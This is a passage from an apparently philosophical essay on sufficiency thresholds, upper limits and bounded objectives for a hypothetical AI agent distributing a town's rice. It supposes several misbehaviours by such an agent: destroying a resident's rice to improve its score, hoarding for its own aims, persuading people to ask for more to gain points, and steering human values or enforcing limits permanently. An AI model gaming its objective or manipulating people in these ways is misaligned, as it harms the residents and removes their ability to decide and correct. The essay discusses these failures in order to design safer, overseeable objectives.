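*Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that people who believe in sufficiency should also accept an upper limit. Although the negative thesis denies that anything above the threshold is a matter for concern, an upper limit can help people below it. With present inequality, average energy use has to reach 43 gigajoules before the poorest tenth have a decent life. Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag's formula implies that about 33 would be enough if every country were as equal as Norway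 or Slovenia. The world average is 55, so this would nearly double what is left after needs are met, from 12 gigajoules to about 22.

Suppose the council sets an upper limit of 25 sacks. Dan is already above it, so the agent cannot give him any of the 7 leftover sacks, and the others can share them. The agent could give Ana, Ben and Cara at most 15 sacks each before they reached the limit, so it could hand out no more than 45 sacks above the threshold, however much rice it grew.

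The effect of the upper limit depends on how the designer writes it. If the agent minimizes the total distance by which people fall below 10 or rise above 25, it can improve its score by burning five of Dan's sacks. A rule against giving anyone more than 25 doesn't reward burning them. But that rule limits only what the agent delivers. The agent could still fill warehouses with rice for its own purposes if another part of its objective gave it a reason to, so a limit on people's shares can't replace a limit on the agent's own aims.

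The council would also have to justify the number. In the corridor, the upper limit depends on how much the environment can bear and how many people have to share it, so it would rise with cleaner technology. Limits on wealth often have another purpose, such as preventing the rich from buying political influence, and a limit set for that purpose could be much lower or higher. An agent can't work out from people's needs which of these purposes the town cares about.

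### Leaving the remainder to the residents

The council might decide that the agent should have no say in how the 7 sacks are used. The agent could put them in a common store, give each resident a claim to 1.75 sacks, and let them do as they like. Since Dan would pay more for rice than the others, Ana, Ben and Cara might sell him their claims at 2 coins a sack. Each of the three would receive 3.5 coins, and Dan would end up with 37 sacks.

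He would have the same amount of rice under the agent that maximizes wants. This time, though, the others have been paid, and Cara could have kept her share to feed some hens. The agent also didn't have to measure or compare anyone's wants.

People would have to decide together on goods they can't divide, such as a bandstand. Hickel and Sullivan suggest several uses for the world's surplus, including recreational facilities, scientific work, and raising the minimum with more housing or computers. People disagree about which is best, but a town's residents can vote on the question and reverse their decision at the next election. They couldn't do that if an agent had already spent the remainder on the option with the highest score.

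The agent could still help by acting on request. For example, if residents ask for a bandstand and the council approves a budget, the agent builds it and stops. But if the agent earns a point for every request it fulfils, it has an unlimited objective again, and it can raise its score by persuading people to ask for more. It should instead treat each request as a separate task with its own limit, and its score should not depend on whether people make requests.

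*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes several ways an AI system could do great harm while trying to ensure that free people get what they want. It might grant any wish, and so end humanity the first time someone asked it to. It might hold people forever to the values they had in the 2020s, or let those values develop but steer them towards its own preferences. Rights and institutions can prevent some of this. For example, the town could refuse any request that pushes someone below a threshold, takes what belongs to someone else, or uses more than the approved budget.

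These safeguards depend on the agent respecting them and on institutions treating people reasonably well. Leaving the remainder to people doesn't guarantee a fair result, since wealthy residents may dominate the vote, and children and future residents have no vote. But a mistake by the council is usually smaller, slower and easier to reverse than a mistake in a powerful maximizer's objective.

### What is lost by stopping

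So far, we have seemed to lose little from a limit except some beer. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka gives a reason to think that how much we lose depends on what is valuable in a life. He separates two meanings of "good enough". An outcome can be above some fixed level, such as a need threshold, or it can be reasonably close to the best the agent could have achieved.

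Hurka finds a fixed level attractive for happiness and other states of mind. If you have had a good lunch and could get a free chocolate bar nearby, you do nothing wrong by staying in your chair, and neither does a bystander who doesn't fetch it for you. We have to help miserable people, but we don't have to make contented people ecstatic. He rejects the comparative version here because it would allow us to relieve only a reasonable share of someone's agony when we could easily relieve all of it.

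Hurka thinks achievement is different. A person as gifted as Bach or Einstein could reach any ordinary level of achievement with little effort. If people only had to achieve enough, he would have no duty to develop his talents further. If twenty good cantatas were enough, Bach could have stopped there, though about 200 of his survive. Hurka finds this unacceptable even apart from the music's value to listeners. He observes that nobody tells gifted children to develop their talents only up to a point.

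If Hurka is right, a town that stopped at ten sacks and a healthy body would miss much of what makes lives good. He claims only that intuitions favor this view on balance, and people who don't share his view of achievement will be less troubled. His argument also concerns a duty to develop one's own talents, so it doesn't follow that an agent should maximize achievement on people's behalf. An agent that composed the other 180 cantatas for Bach would have produced more music but taken away his achievement. Bach needed time, paper, an organ and some singers. Hurka's argument therefore supports leaving people plenty of resources beyond their needs more than it supports giving the agent an unlimited objective.

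The loss could be much greater over the long term. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* calls it "a waste of a universe" if people end up confined to a small, safe habitat when they could have filled the stars with life. That passage is about what an AI system might leave to humanity, but the same complaint would apply to an agent that met everyone's needs and then prevented anything further.

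How much would be lost by stopping once needs are met depends on how value grows with resources. Suppose a civilization could one day use a million times the resources that its needs require. If value rises in proportion, because there could be a million times as many good lives, stopping at sufficiency forgoes 99.9999 per cent of the possible value. Suppose instead that the population stays the same, that a person with enough has a well-being of 5, and that each tenfold increase in resources adds 1. A million times the resources would raise well-being to 11, so stopping forgoes a little over half. If Hurka is right about happiness and happiness is all that matters, nobody has a duty to provide the rest.

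These figures are for a permanent stop, and a temporary one would lose far less. If a civilization could last a million years, and its value were spread evenly over that time, a pause of a century would lose at most one ten-thousandth of the total. The pause would be worth it if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than 0.01 percentage points. That is a strong reason to let a powerful agent stop once needs are met while people decide what they want from the remaining resources, provided they can lift the limit later. If the agent enforced the limit on everyone forever, the loss would be very large.
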